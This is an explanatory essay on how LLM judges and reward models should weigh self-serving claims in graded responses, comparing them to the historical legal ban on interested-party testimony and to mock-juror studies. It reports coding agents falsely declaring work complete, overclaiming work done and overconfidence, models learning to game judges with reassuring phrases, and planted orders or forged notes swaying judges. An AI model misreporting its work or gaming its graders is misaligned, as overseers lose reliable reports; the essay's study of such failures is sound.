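# How AI judges weigh what a response says in its own favour

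## What it means for a response to speak for itself

Language models now grade much of what other language models write. People used to do this work by hand, slowly and at some expense. Automatic measures took over part of the work, but they compare an answer with a fixed reference, which works poorly for open-ended writing. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models then offered a third option, since they can apply a scoring guide to any number of answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the three main uses of these grades as measuring how well models perform, improving them through training, and building datasets.

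A response being graded often contains remarks in its own favour, such as that the author is sure, that a specialist approved the answer, or that the tests ran without errors. Such a remark may be true, and it may be the only evidence available, but it comes from the party that gains if the grader believes it. Courts have the same problem with witnesses who have a stake in the verdict.

### A finished job and its report

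*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6, working as a coding agent, broke a feature it had earlier added to cleo, an open-source Python library. The feature was a set of three decorators, labels placed above a function, in this case to register it as a command. In a new conversation, with no memory of the first, the agent was asked to make the three decorators stack on a single function. It rewrote the code, tested it and submitted it as finished. Hidden tests then showed that two of the decorators no longer registered anything when used alone.

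Suppose that a language model had to grade this job from the agent's messages and the new code, and nothing else.

| Statement in the agent's messages | What a judge needs in order to check it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the command decorator now completes the registration (paraphrase) | The new code | Yes |
| "all 41 application tests pass" | The log of the test run, or a way to run the tests | Yes |
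| "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" | The previous request and its tests | No |
| "Implementation and validation are complete." | The hidden tests | No |

The judge can confirm from the code what the decorators now do, but it must take the rest on trust, including the test result. That result was true but less reassuring than it sounds, because the 41 tests did not cover the behaviour that the change broke.

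A response makes a claim on its own behalf when it says something about its own correctness, sources, author or how it was produced that would raise its score if the judge believed it. The claim is unverifiable for a particular judge if that judge cannot check it with the material it has, though another judge might be able to.

### Judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model used to score a response or choose the better of two. You et al. write it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is whatever else the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. C may include a scoring guide, a reference answer or part of a log. In this basic form, the judge cannot look anything up, so its only evidence is x and C.

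A reward model also grades, but it returns only a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the preferred one, and then train another model to write responses that earn higher numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, which goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

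P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the preferred responses in the data tend to score higher. The formula has no separate term for truth. If annotators tended to pick answers that contained "I checked this", the reward model can learn to reward the phrase, and a bonus of 1 would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%.

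A standard reward model reads only the prompt and the response, not logs or files, so it can verify almost no statement about how the response was produced.

### Checkable by whom

If an agent writes "I ran the tests", nobody can tell from the text alone whether it did, but a quick search of its command log would show it. A survey by You and colleagues describes two such gaps. The text may leave out the state of the world, such as the contents of a folder or the result of running a program, or the judge may lack a fact, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. The survey covers systems that let the judge check by opening files, running code or searching for documents. There are several levels of verification between reading a text and redoing the work behind it.

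Access does not guarantee a good verdict, though. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a test of whether five judge models could tell real successes from false ones on tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Some judges received the full task specification, which was more than the agent had. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

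A judge can sometimes produce evidence that a response leaves out. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models grade answers to school arithmetic problems without a reference answer. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate answer still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. So a judge that can do the sum can check a claim like "the total is 42, and I am sure", but only if it actually works out the total.

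### Confidence, credentials and work done

Claims on a response's own behalf come in three kinds, and each calls for a different check.

Some responses express confidence, with phrases such as "certainly" or "I am 95% sure". A single response cannot show whether that confidence is justified, because that depends on how often the same source is right at that level of confidence, which takes many graded answers to measure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22%.

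Some claims that a response makes in its own favour rest on credentials or sources, such as "a cardiologist reviewed this", "the guideline recommends it" or "the receipt is attached". Checking them means going to the person or the document. A judge may lean on a credential even when it has better evidence. In one trace from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to an agent's workspace both saw that the agent had sorted its files correctly. The experimenters had also told one of them, in a made-up note, that a domain expert had verified the agent's failure. That judge invented a doubt about which folder counted and ruled that the agent had failed. The note in this case counted against the response, and a single trace cannot show how often this happens.

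The third kind of claim is about work done, such as "I ran the tests" or "I read every file". Most of these claims can be checked against logs, and they need checking because agents do report work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found this with file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. One sentence can mix all three kinds, as in "I checked this against the guideline and am certain".

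### How far a claim should move belief

An unverifiable claim can still be evidence. Its value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the claim appears when the thing it supports is true than when that thing is false. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 1.5 to 1. The phrase "I checked this" appears in 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the odds for an answer containing the phrase to about 1.69 to 1, a probability of about 63%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 answers, 540 right ones and 320 wrong ones contain the phrase, and 540 out of 860 is 63%. The model may have sincerely checked many of those 320 wrong answers.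 The ratio measures how strongly the phrase indicates that an answer is right, which depends only partly on the model's honesty.

In this example, the absence of the phrase is stronger evidence than its presence. Only 60 right answers and 80 wrong ones lack it, so an answer without it has a 43% chance of being right. If exactly one of two answers is right, and only one of the two carries the phrase, the odds that the one with the phrase is right are (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1), or 2.25 to 1. A judge comparing two answers therefore has more reason to heed the phrase than a judge scoring a single answer, as long as right answers seldom omit it.

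Suppose a judge treats the phrase as three times as likely to appear in a right answer as in a wrong one. It multiplies 1.5 by 3 to get odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, which is 19 points too high for every answer that contains the phrase. If developers then use this judge's scores as a training reward, the model gets a higher reward for including the phrase, whatever it did beforehand. Once every answer contains the phrase, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's belief should stay at 60%, but it will still rise to 82% unless someone corrects the judge.

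Zhou measured a similar decline in the evidential value of a judge's verdicts, rather than of a phrase. At first, the judge accepted 65% of a small model's wrong answers and about 96% of its right ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. After the model trained on those verdicts, the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and the same share of the right ones as before, and the ratio fell to about 1.07. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller where the model was usually right.

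The worth of a claim also depends on what its author had to do before making it. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four models design mechanical parts by writing code, and then measured the parts. Working in one pass, the models declared the part "DONE" on 153 of 156 attempts. The success rate was 64.1% both for all attempts and for those declared "DONE", so the word was no evidence that a part was right. In a second condition, the software refused a "DONE" until the agent had seen measurements of its final part. Success rose to 77.6%, and 96.0% of the parts that agents declared finished were right. All 121 good attempts carried the word and only 5 of the 35 bad ones did, a likelihood ratio of 7. When agents received the same measurements without that rule, only 67.6% of the parts they declared finished were right. This suggests that the rule caused the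 difference, although the researchers ran two of the four models three months apart in the two conditions.

Elsewhere the ratio is at or below 1. In a sample of 600 submissions, half of them wrong, Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents claimed success in 79.3% of the wrong ones and 69.7% of the right ones. Most of the gap comes from one model, Claude Fable 5. The other four averaged about 83% for wrong submissions and 80% for right ones, so it is safer to treat a claim of success as no evidence either way than as a mild reason for doubt.

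Self-reports in formal mathematics are far more accurate. *AutoformBench* (2026) covers agents that write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents left 2,969 reports on whether they had solved a problem, and 2,959 agreed with an independent grader. The other ten all falsely claimed success. The reports are probably this accurate because an agent can check a proof in Lean before it reports, whereas a model designing a flange in one pass has no such check. Smyth and colleagues add that harder or duller tasks take more effort to do but no more effort to report as done.

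A judge cannot see any of this in the word "DONE". The judge would need to know how the agent worked and how often agents like it are wrong, and the response contains neither.

### Claims and planted orders

A response can also contain an order to the judge, such as to ignore the scoring guide and award full marks. An order gives no reason to think the answer is right. When it works, it is because the judge follows text that it should only be grading. The remedy is to keep the developer's instructions separate from the text being graded. This doesn't help with claims, because a judge that never follows a planted order may still accept "I ran the tests" as true. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) treat answer explanations and imitations of a system prompt as separate types of text that can fool a judge, and one of their judges accepted the explanations three times as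 often as the imitations.

Some messages both make a claim and give an instruction. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested language models that approve or deny customers' requests under written rules. In one forged note, a supposed supervisor claimed to have already approved the request and told the reviewer to process it that day. The rules plainly excluded all of these requests. Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of them with reasoning on and 3.6% with it off. Approval rates alone don't show whether the model believed the supervisor's claim or obeyed the instruction.

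### Admissibility and weight

Lawyers distinguish between the admissibility of evidence and its weight. Evidence is admissible if the fact-finder, meaning whoever decides what happened, may consider it. Its weight is how much it then counts. In a jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jurors decide the weight, ideally without hearing what the judge has excluded. An AI evaluator usually has no such division of labour. A developer can exclude a claim by deleting it before the evaluator reads the response, or can leave it in and ask the evaluator to discount it. Excluding a claim treats its likelihood ratio as 1, which discards little information if the true ratio is 1.125 and a lot if it is 7.

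Yao and colleagues labelled the customer's words as unverified and told the reviewer to decide on the verified facts, so a customer's statement about a missing item should have carried no weight. They measure weight as the share of requests that a reviewer approves when the statement is present. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused an insurance claim for broken kitchenware because the file held no proof of ownership. The customer replied that the receipt was attached, and Haiku approved the claim although there was no receipt. It refused a fresh copy of the claim that included the same words as a note. Across the test cases, with reasoning on, Haiku approved 22.4% of such follow-ups and 3.0% of such fresh requests, on identical evidence. A firmer instruction, that everything the customer writes is unverified, held approvals of follow-ups to 5.2% or below in three of the four model families.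 It also made Haiku approve fewer requests in which the verified facts did supply the missing item.

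## The common-law ban on testimony by interested parties

Between roughly 1600 and 1850, English and American courts barred both sides in a civil suit and the defendant in a criminal trial from testifying, as Abraham explains in *The Common Law Prohibition on Party Testimony* (2009). They also barred any other witness with an "interest" in the result. Judges had developed the ban case by case, as part of the common law that the American colonies took over from England, and it took legislation to end it.

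### Who could not testify

Courts had settled the ban on testimony by parties by the end of the sixteenth century and extended it to other interested witnesses in the seventeenth, according to Popper's *History and Development of the Accused's Right to Testify* (1962). The interest generally had to be financial. Abraham and White's *The Transformation of the Civil Trial* (2017) gives an example from an 1842 treatise by the Harvard law professor Simon Greenleaf. If a coach ran into the plaintiff's cart, the plaintiff's own driver could not testify for him, because a plaintiff who lost might sue the driver. The driver could testify only if the plaintiff first signed away the right to sue him. A witness who merely felt bound in honour to help the plaintiff could testify, and the jury decided how much to believe him.

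The money test excluded some fairly neutral witnesses and admitted some very partial ones. Oldham's *Truth-Telling in the Eighteenth-Century English Courtroom* (1994) lists cases in which close relatives of the parties testified. Judges also made exceptions where nobody else could know the facts. A burglary victim could testify even though he stood to collect ten pounds on a conviction, since he might have been alone at the time. Judges sometimes disagreed about which side a witness's financial interest favoured. When a plaintiff sued several people and one of them gave up the case, some judges let him testify for the others, while other judges refused because his evidence might reduce the damages he would have to pay.

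### Perjury, the oath and the jury

Jeffrey Gilbert, whose eighteenth-century treatise gave the standard justification, argued that people put their own immediate advantage before the general good. The law therefore barred interested parties from testifying, "to prevent their sliding into Perjury". He thought this excluded no useful evidence, because such testimony could never give anyone a rational ground for belief. In effect, he gave all interested testimony a likelihood ratio of 1. Greenleaf still gave much the same reasons in 1842.

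Fisher (1997), in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector*, gives another reason for the ban, one that has little to do with accuracy. Early criminal courts rested their authority on the belief that an oath before God compelled people to tell the truth. If two sworn witnesses contradicted each other, the oath had visibly failed with at least one of them. Courts avoided this by letting only one side swear. Criminal defendants could address the jury, but not under oath, and until about 1700 people on trial for serious crimes could not call sworn witnesses either. Where sworn witnesses did conflict, a rule from *Bethel's Case* (1681) directed jurors to conclude that one was mistaken before they called either a liar.

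Abraham and White go further and argue that early civil trials aimed to settle disputes without upsetting the social order, and that finding out what had happened was only one goal. Their argument is largely inference, because very few records of testimony in civil trials survive from the period.

Judges also doubted that jurors could spot a lie. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, complained in *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830) that judges had shown "extreme distrust" of juries. The doubt was more reasonable in 1650 than in 1850. For much of the period lawyers did little cross-examination, so a false story might go unchallenged.

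Modern judges tell jurors that they alone decide which witnesses to believe, but Fisher shows that this role is recent. Before the middle of the sixteenth century, only the prosecution could call witnesses in a criminal trial. From about 1700, sworn defence witnesses could contradict sworn prosecution witnesses. Jurors did not have to choose between the oaths of the accuser and the accused until after 1850. Each change gave juries more lies to detect. Yet Fisher finds that the biggest changes came from events outside the courts, not from any principled belief in jurors' skill at detecting lies. There is little evidence that ordinary people do much better than chance at telling truth from lies.

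On Fisher's account, a jury gives a verdict without reasons. Nobody outside the jury room learns which witness the jurors believed or why, so their mistakes stay hidden and the courts keep the public's confidence. A reward model also gives a verdict without reasons, but its developers can test it on thousands of answers they already know to be right or wrong, while courts seldom have known answers to check verdicts against.

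### Bentham's case against exclusion

Bentham accepted that interest gives people a motive to lie, but he denied that they always act on it. In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), which Popper quotes at length, he compared interest to a force pulling a waggon, which moves only if the pull is stronger than whatever holds it back. Assuming that any interest will produce a lie is like expecting a harnessed flea to pull the waggon at the pace of a mail coach. Punishment, shame and religion all hold a witness back from lying, and a court that excluded everyone with some motive to lie would have no witnesses left. Interest is therefore a reason to discount testimony, by an amount that depends on the size of the interest and the strength of the restraints.

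Exclusion also keeps out true evidence along with false. *The Rationale of Punishment* makes this argument about witnesses excluded for past crimes, but it applies to parties too. In Bentham's example, one poor man beats another in front of a single witness, a convicted perjurer. Neither man can afford a bribe, so the witness has no reason to lie. The court still refuses to hear him, and the attacker goes free. Bentham thought that judges had made the rule as though courts always had enough other witnesses to do without the worst ones. Courts seldom have that choice with parties, who may be the only two people who know what happened between them.

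Bentham thought that a lie does harm only if it misleads the fact-finder, and to do that the liar must keep the story consistent and plausible to the end. Jurors can see that a plaintiff wants to win. He expected jurors to be, if anything, too suspicious, at least of convicted witnesses.

Bentham's argument is strong only if fact-finders discount interested testimony roughly as much as they should, and he had no measurements of whether they do. Suppose the odds are even that a train failed to sound its whistle, and the injured plaintiff is the only witness. Suppose also that plaintiffs in this position swear there was no whistle in 95% of the cases where that is true and 60% of those where it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a jury that weighs the testimony correctly moves from 50% to 61%. Excluding the testimony leaves the jury at 50%, 11 points too low. But a jury that treats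 the ratio as 6 ends up at 86%, 25 points too high, so it would have been more accurate without the testimony.

His opponents had a better argument than Gilbert's. They said the figure would not stay at 60%, because more parties would prepare false stories once they were allowed to testify. The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen wrote in 1863 that letting prisoners testify would almost force them to commit perjury every time. Others predicted that juries would hear so many worthless denials that they would stop believing any defendant, even the innocent.

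John Appleton, a Maine judge who followed Bentham, replied that courts presumed the defendant innocent and then heard only the accuser. He also pointed out that excluding evidence can help the guilty escape. Stephen later changed his mind because experience had convinced him that questioning helped innocent prisoners, many of whom were poor and had lawyers who barely prepared their cases.

Bentham proposed replacing binding rules with cautionary instructions to fact-finders about how to weigh suspect evidence (Twining, *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*, 2019). An introductory work on evidence in Bentham's *The Works, Volume VI* (1843) lists the safeguards he thought useful: punishment, shame, questioning, opposing evidence, writing and publicity. It classes oaths and exclusion as "false securities".

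### How the ban ended

Parliament lifted the ban in stages. Lord Denman's Act of 1843 admitted interested witnesses but still kept out the parties themselves. The county courts, which handled most of the country's litigation, then began to hear parties as well. The Spectator of 3 May 1851 reported that 45 of 46 county court judges thought the practice had worked well. This was only a survey of opinion, but the judges had tried the practice themselves. The article also noted that the old rule already had many exceptions. Parties routinely gave sworn written statements, and victims of crime testified against the accused. The Spectator argued that if interest lowers the value of testimony, a court should weigh the testimony before rejecting it. Parliament let parties testify in civil cases later that year.

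In the United States, Michigan let interested witnesses other than parties testify in 1846, and Connecticut let parties testify in 1848. Abraham and White count nine more states in the 1850s and eighteen in the 1860s, and every state had followed by 1904. States usually let criminal defendants testify later. The dates below come from Popper and from Abraham and White.

| Jurisdiction | Parties may testify in civil cases | Defendants may testify in criminal cases |
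|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1848 | 1867 |
| England | 1851 | 1898 |
| Ohio | 1853 | 1867 |
| Maine | 1856 | 1864 |
| Massachusetts | 1857 | 1866 |
| New York | 1857 | 1869 |

Georgia was the last state to keep the ban, and it allowed defendants only an unsworn statement. In *Ferguson v. Georgia* (1961), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not stop a defendant's lawyer from questioning him during that statement, but did not decide whether the ban on sworn testimony was constitutional.

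Twining, drawing on a 1997 history by Christopher Allen, thinks Bentham's direct influence on these reforms has been exaggerated. The law moved in the direction Bentham wanted, but slowly, and changes generally needed the support of the legal profession, which he had spent his life attacking.

Part of the ban survived the reforms in Dead Man's statutes, which stop a party from testifying about dealings with someone who has since died and cannot give their side. Wallis, in *Outdated Form of Evidentiary Law* (2005), surveyed nine states that still had such a law.

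### What the ban did to injury claims

Abraham and White argue that the ban held back tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligent injury. A person hit by a train was often the only one who could describe what had happened or how much it hurt. The rule also favoured companies. In many states a railroad could release an employee from liability and then call him as an eyewitness, while the jury heard the plaintiff's account second-hand, if at all.

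The evidence for an effect on the number of claims is thin, as Abraham and White admit, partly because courts kept few records of testimony before the 1880s. They searched published opinions that mention negligence for the words "the plaintiff testified" and found virtually none from before 1850, 13 from the 1850s and 264 from the 1870s. But the ban had kept plaintiffs from testifying, so the phrase would have become more common once it ended even if the number of suits had stayed the same.

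Counts of suits are a better test, and they give the theory little support. In St Louis, tort suits did not rise immediately after Missouri's repeal in 1866. In one Wisconsin county, only trespass suits increased in the decade after repeal. The Civil War and the growth of industry also changed the number of accidents in these years. The ban probably suppressed some claims, but nobody can say how many.

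A Massachusetts case from 1864 shows more clearly what juries had been missing. A man hit by a train as he stepped off a station platform testified that he had no warning until it was twenty or thirty feet away. He also said he did not recall looking in the direction it came from until he was stepping onto the track. The second statement could have hurt his case, because in Massachusetts an injured plaintiff had to show that he had not been careless himself. Under the old rule, the jury would have heard neither statement from him.

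### Penalties and questions

Once parties could testify, courts needed other ways to test what they said. Fisher lists three tools that jurors have inside the courtroom, which are the oath, the witness's demeanour and cross-examination. Where these are missing, courts usually keep the statement from the jury under the rule against hearsay, which excludes most statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. A finished response resembles hearsay because its author has taken no oath, shows no demeanour and answers no questions. The loss of demeanour may not matter much, since people read it badly.

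The oath now works mainly through the penalty for perjury, which deters lying only if the speaker has something to lose and someone may later uncover the lie. An AI evaluator that reads only a finished text has no such threat to rely on, because a court cannot send a language model to prison and the evaluator gives its score before anyone learns whether the claim was true. Developers can create incentives during training, for example by rewarding models that admit their faults, but then they need some way to find the faults.

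In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer asks the witness about details that a false story may not cover and compares the answers with other evidence. Reformers relied heavily on this when they argued that courts could safely let parties testify. In the train example, suppose cross-examination exposes half of the false accounts and leaves the true ones standing. The share of false cases with a surviving claim falls from 60% to 30%, and the likelihood ratio doubles to about 3.2. A jury should now be 76% sure that a surviving account is true.

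An evaluator that has only a finished text cannot ask questions, like a court reading an affidavit (a written statement made under oath). The Spectator's article argued that affidavits invite more perjury than open questioning does, because a lawyer can prepare them in private and avoid awkward facts without writing anything false.

Some evaluation systems let a judge ask follow-up questions. This helps only if the judge can compare the answers with something, because Yao and colleagues found that a reply can sway a judge even when it adds no evidence.

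### Personal knowledge, bolstering and corroboration

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which have governed trials in US federal courts since 1975, also limit who may testify about what. Under Rule 602, a witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence for the fact-finder to conclude that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own testimony can be enough, such as "I was standing at the crossing". Experts come under separate rules, chiefly Rule 702.

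This requirement works only if someone can ask the witness how they know, and it works better with an outside record of where the witness was. A judge with only a finished text has no one to question and no such record. For a claim such as "all the tests pass", the log of the run would supply the missing foundation.

Rule 608 limits bolstering, which means building up a witness's credibility before anyone has questioned it. A plaintiff's lawyer cannot call a neighbour to swear that the plaintiff is honest until the other side has attacked the plaintiff's character for truthfulness. The rule depends on an opponent who can choose whether to attack and a trial judge who can keep the evidence from the jury unless that happens.

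No one fills either role for an evaluator that receives a complete response. It has already read "I am always careful to verify my work" before it can decide to disregard the sentence. Still, this is among the easiest of these limits to copy, because a separate program could delete the sentence before the evaluator reads it. The program would need no record of whether the author is careful.

Corroboration means support from an independent source, and the law now seldom requires it. Twining names treason and perjury among the rare exceptions. The US Constitution, for example, requires two witnesses to the same overt act of treason, unless the accused confesses in open court. A text cannot corroborate itself, so a response that mentions its successful tests in three places still provides only one source for that claim.

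However, an AI evaluator with access to outside records can be better placed than a jury. Nobody recorded most nineteenth-century accidents as they happened, but the software that runs an agent can log every command.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

Even while the ban was in force, some courts allowed parties to testify against their own interest. In an 1849 Texas case, a plaintiff wanted to call one of the defendants as a witness, and the defendant was willing. Justice Lipscomb concluded that the defendant's interest did not bar his testimony. He quoted Lord Denman's view that the reason for excluding a witness does not apply when his interest runs against the side that calls him. Lipscomb also found it odd that New York courts refused such testimony, since a party's damaging admissions out of court already counted as evidence.

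Likelihood ratios show why damaging statements deserve more trust than favourable ones. Suppose agents whose tests all pass say so 99% of the time and wrongly report a failure 1% of the time. Agents with a failing test admit it 40% of the time and claim that all tests pass the other 60%. "All tests pass" then has a likelihood ratio of 99 / 60, or 1.65, in favour of success. "A test failed" has a ratio of 40 / 1, or 40, in favour of failure. The report of a failure is stronger evidence, even though it comes from the same agents, because few of them have any reason to invent one.

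Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence admit damaging statements more readily than self-serving ones. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements from the hearsay rule when the other side offers them against that party, even if they were not damaging when made. The usual explanation is fairness, since a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The rule does not let a party introduce its own earlier statements in its favour.

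Rule 804(b)(3) is based more directly on reliability. It applies to anyone unavailable to testify, and it admits a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the self-incriminating parts of a confession. For example, a suspect who admits to carrying drugs and adds that someone else was in charge has made one statement against his interest and one that may help him.

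An AI evaluator can apply this principle to a finished text without penalties, questioning or outside records. It only needs to know what the author stands to gain, which for a response under evaluation is a higher score. It can trust "I could not run two of the tests" more than "the other 39 pass", and it should judge the two parts separately, as the court did in *Williamson*. This works only while admissions tend to lower the score. If the evaluator raises scores for candour, admissions become self-serving, and models in training will learn to make them whether or not they are true.

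## What moves mock jurors, human and simulated

Bentham could not measure how far jurors discount the word of interested parties. Psychologists now study the question with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. Because the trial is invented, the experimenter can change one detail, such as how sure a witness sounds, and compare the verdicts. But unlike real jurors, most mock jurors decide alone after reading a few pages of text, and nobody goes to prison. Researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment on language models that play jurors and judges.

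### Sure witnesses and their mistakes

People tend to believe a witness who sounds certain. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) examined how a mistake affects that witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half of the versions, the witness also mistakenly said the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim reported. Readers found the sure witness more credible when there was no mistake and less credible when there was one. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted doubt was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure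 witness who made none. However, each version had only about a dozen readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between those two.

The second experiment used 103 students and two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first the students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one. They switched after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The confident witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it gave the students evidence of how reliable that witness's certainty was.

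A witness who makes a mistake shows poor calibration only if he was sure he was right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only while they know nothing else about the source. Once they learn how the source's confidence relates to its accuracy, they judge by that instead. They also consider whether the source had good reason to be sure. In one experiment, a confident witness who had made a mistake regained his credibility when participants learned that the mistake was reasonable.

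Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated that experiment online and added a new one, after registering their predictions. Two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one witness was certain of the identification. At three points, as they learned more, participants chose which witness to believe.

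| What participants had learned so far | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (108 people)** | |
| Only the two statements | 63% |
| Both witnesses had identified the wrong man | 22% |
| The real passenger had an identical twin, who also knew the driver | 63% |
| **Experiment 2 (109 people)** | |
| Only the two statements | 65% |
| Both witnesses had identified the right man | 74% |
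| Camera footage showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face | 49% |

Participants had to pick one of the two witnesses, so 50% means no preference. Over both experiments, 139 of 217 people (64%) initially chose the confident witness, a modest advantage. The mistake had a much larger effect, lowering the confident witness's credibility from 4.38 to 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the unsure witness's rose slightly, from 3.79 to 4.10. The story of the twin raised the confident witness's credibility back to 4.07.

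The second experiment is closer to the problem of unverifiable claims. The confident witness was right about the passenger but still lost credibility because he had only been guessing. In effect, participants applied Rule 602's requirement that witnesses have personal knowledge. They could do so only after the experimenters told them about the camera footage, because nothing in the witness's statement showed that he was guessing.

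### What one mistake should cost

To see why a single error can do so much damage, suppose that nine witnesses in ten are careful, and are right 95% of the time when they say they are certain. The tenth is a bluffer, who always says he is certain and is right 60% of the time. A statement of certainty from an unknown witness is then right 91.5% of the time. If one such statement turns out to be wrong, the odds that the witness is careful fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, because bluffers' confident statements are wrong eight times as often as those of careful witnesses (40% against 5%). His next confident statement has a 79% chance of being right.

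The witness who admitted doubt about the passenger cannot be a bluffer, since bluffers never admit doubt. When he says he is certain who caused the accident, he has a 95% chance of being right, whether or not he was wrong about the passenger.

On these figures, the unsure witness deserved slightly more trust from the beginning, but participants trusted him less. They may have assumed that the witness who was certain about the passenger had a better view of everything else, which is a fair guess if careful witnesses are common.

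How a speaker expresses confidence also matters. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose a partner for a task with a cash prize. The task was to guess emotions from photographs of faces. Half the participants read statements from two candidates. One was confident that he had beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned his score. One man stretched his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

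The share choosing the confident candidate fell from 68% to 40% among people who had read the statements, but hardly changed among those who had watched the videos, from 69% to 67%. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave similar results. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call plausible deniability. A low score disproves a candidate's claim that "I did better than most", but a candidate who only looks relaxed has made no claim about the score. In a later experiment, a confident manner did count against the candidate once it clearly referred to their performance.

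A written answer can have a confident manner too. "I am certain the dose is 40 mg" commits its author to a claim that may later be proved wrong. Fluent prose in a specialist's vocabulary also suggests competence, but a style can't be proved wrong. If AI judges react as these participants did, a record of past errors would make them discount the word "certain", but the style would still sway them.

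Discounting also takes effort, because a listener has to remember what the source said, how firmly, and whether it was true. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged 5 and 6 in four experiments. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to judge a source, but only the adults marked down sources whose confidence did not match their accuracy. The adults did this less well while doing a second task.

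### Credentials and the two routes of persuasion

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion can take two routes. Listeners either weigh the arguments, which is the central route, or take the peripheral route and go by signs that are easier to read, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes confidence as another such sign. Listeners take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to follow the content, so credentials should matter most under this model when the content is hard to follow.

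Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this prediction in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). They showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They made four versions of the trial by varying the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content. Only 13 or 14 jurors watched each version, too few to say how large the effect of credentials is.

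The result fits the two-route model, but a rational juror with only one way of thinking would behave in much the same way. Suppose that the odds are even before the expert speaks, and that strong credentials have a likelihood ratio of 2. A juror who can follow the testimony finds it convincing, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and reaches 90%. The credentials raise this to about 95%. A juror who cannot follow the testimony learns nothing from its content and stays at 50%, which the same credentials raise to 67%. The credentials add 5 points for the first juror and 17 for the second, although both jurors give them the same weight.

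A credential is likely to sway an AI judge most on questions it cannot work out for itself. On those questions, nobody would notice from the judge's reasoning that the credential had decided the matter. Relying on the credential is reasonable only if it is informative, and a model can write "as a board-certified cardiologist" as easily before a wrong answer as a right one.

An experimenter could run Cooper and colleagues' design on AI judges, with easy and hard questions and with credentials that are absent, real or invented. If a judge gives invented credentials no weight, they should have no effect on its judgments at either level of difficulty. The two-route model predicts that a judge able to follow the evidence will rely on it. One trace from *Grounded but Not Immune* seems to conflict with that prediction, because the judge could see the correctly sorted files and still deferred to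 the made-up expert's note.

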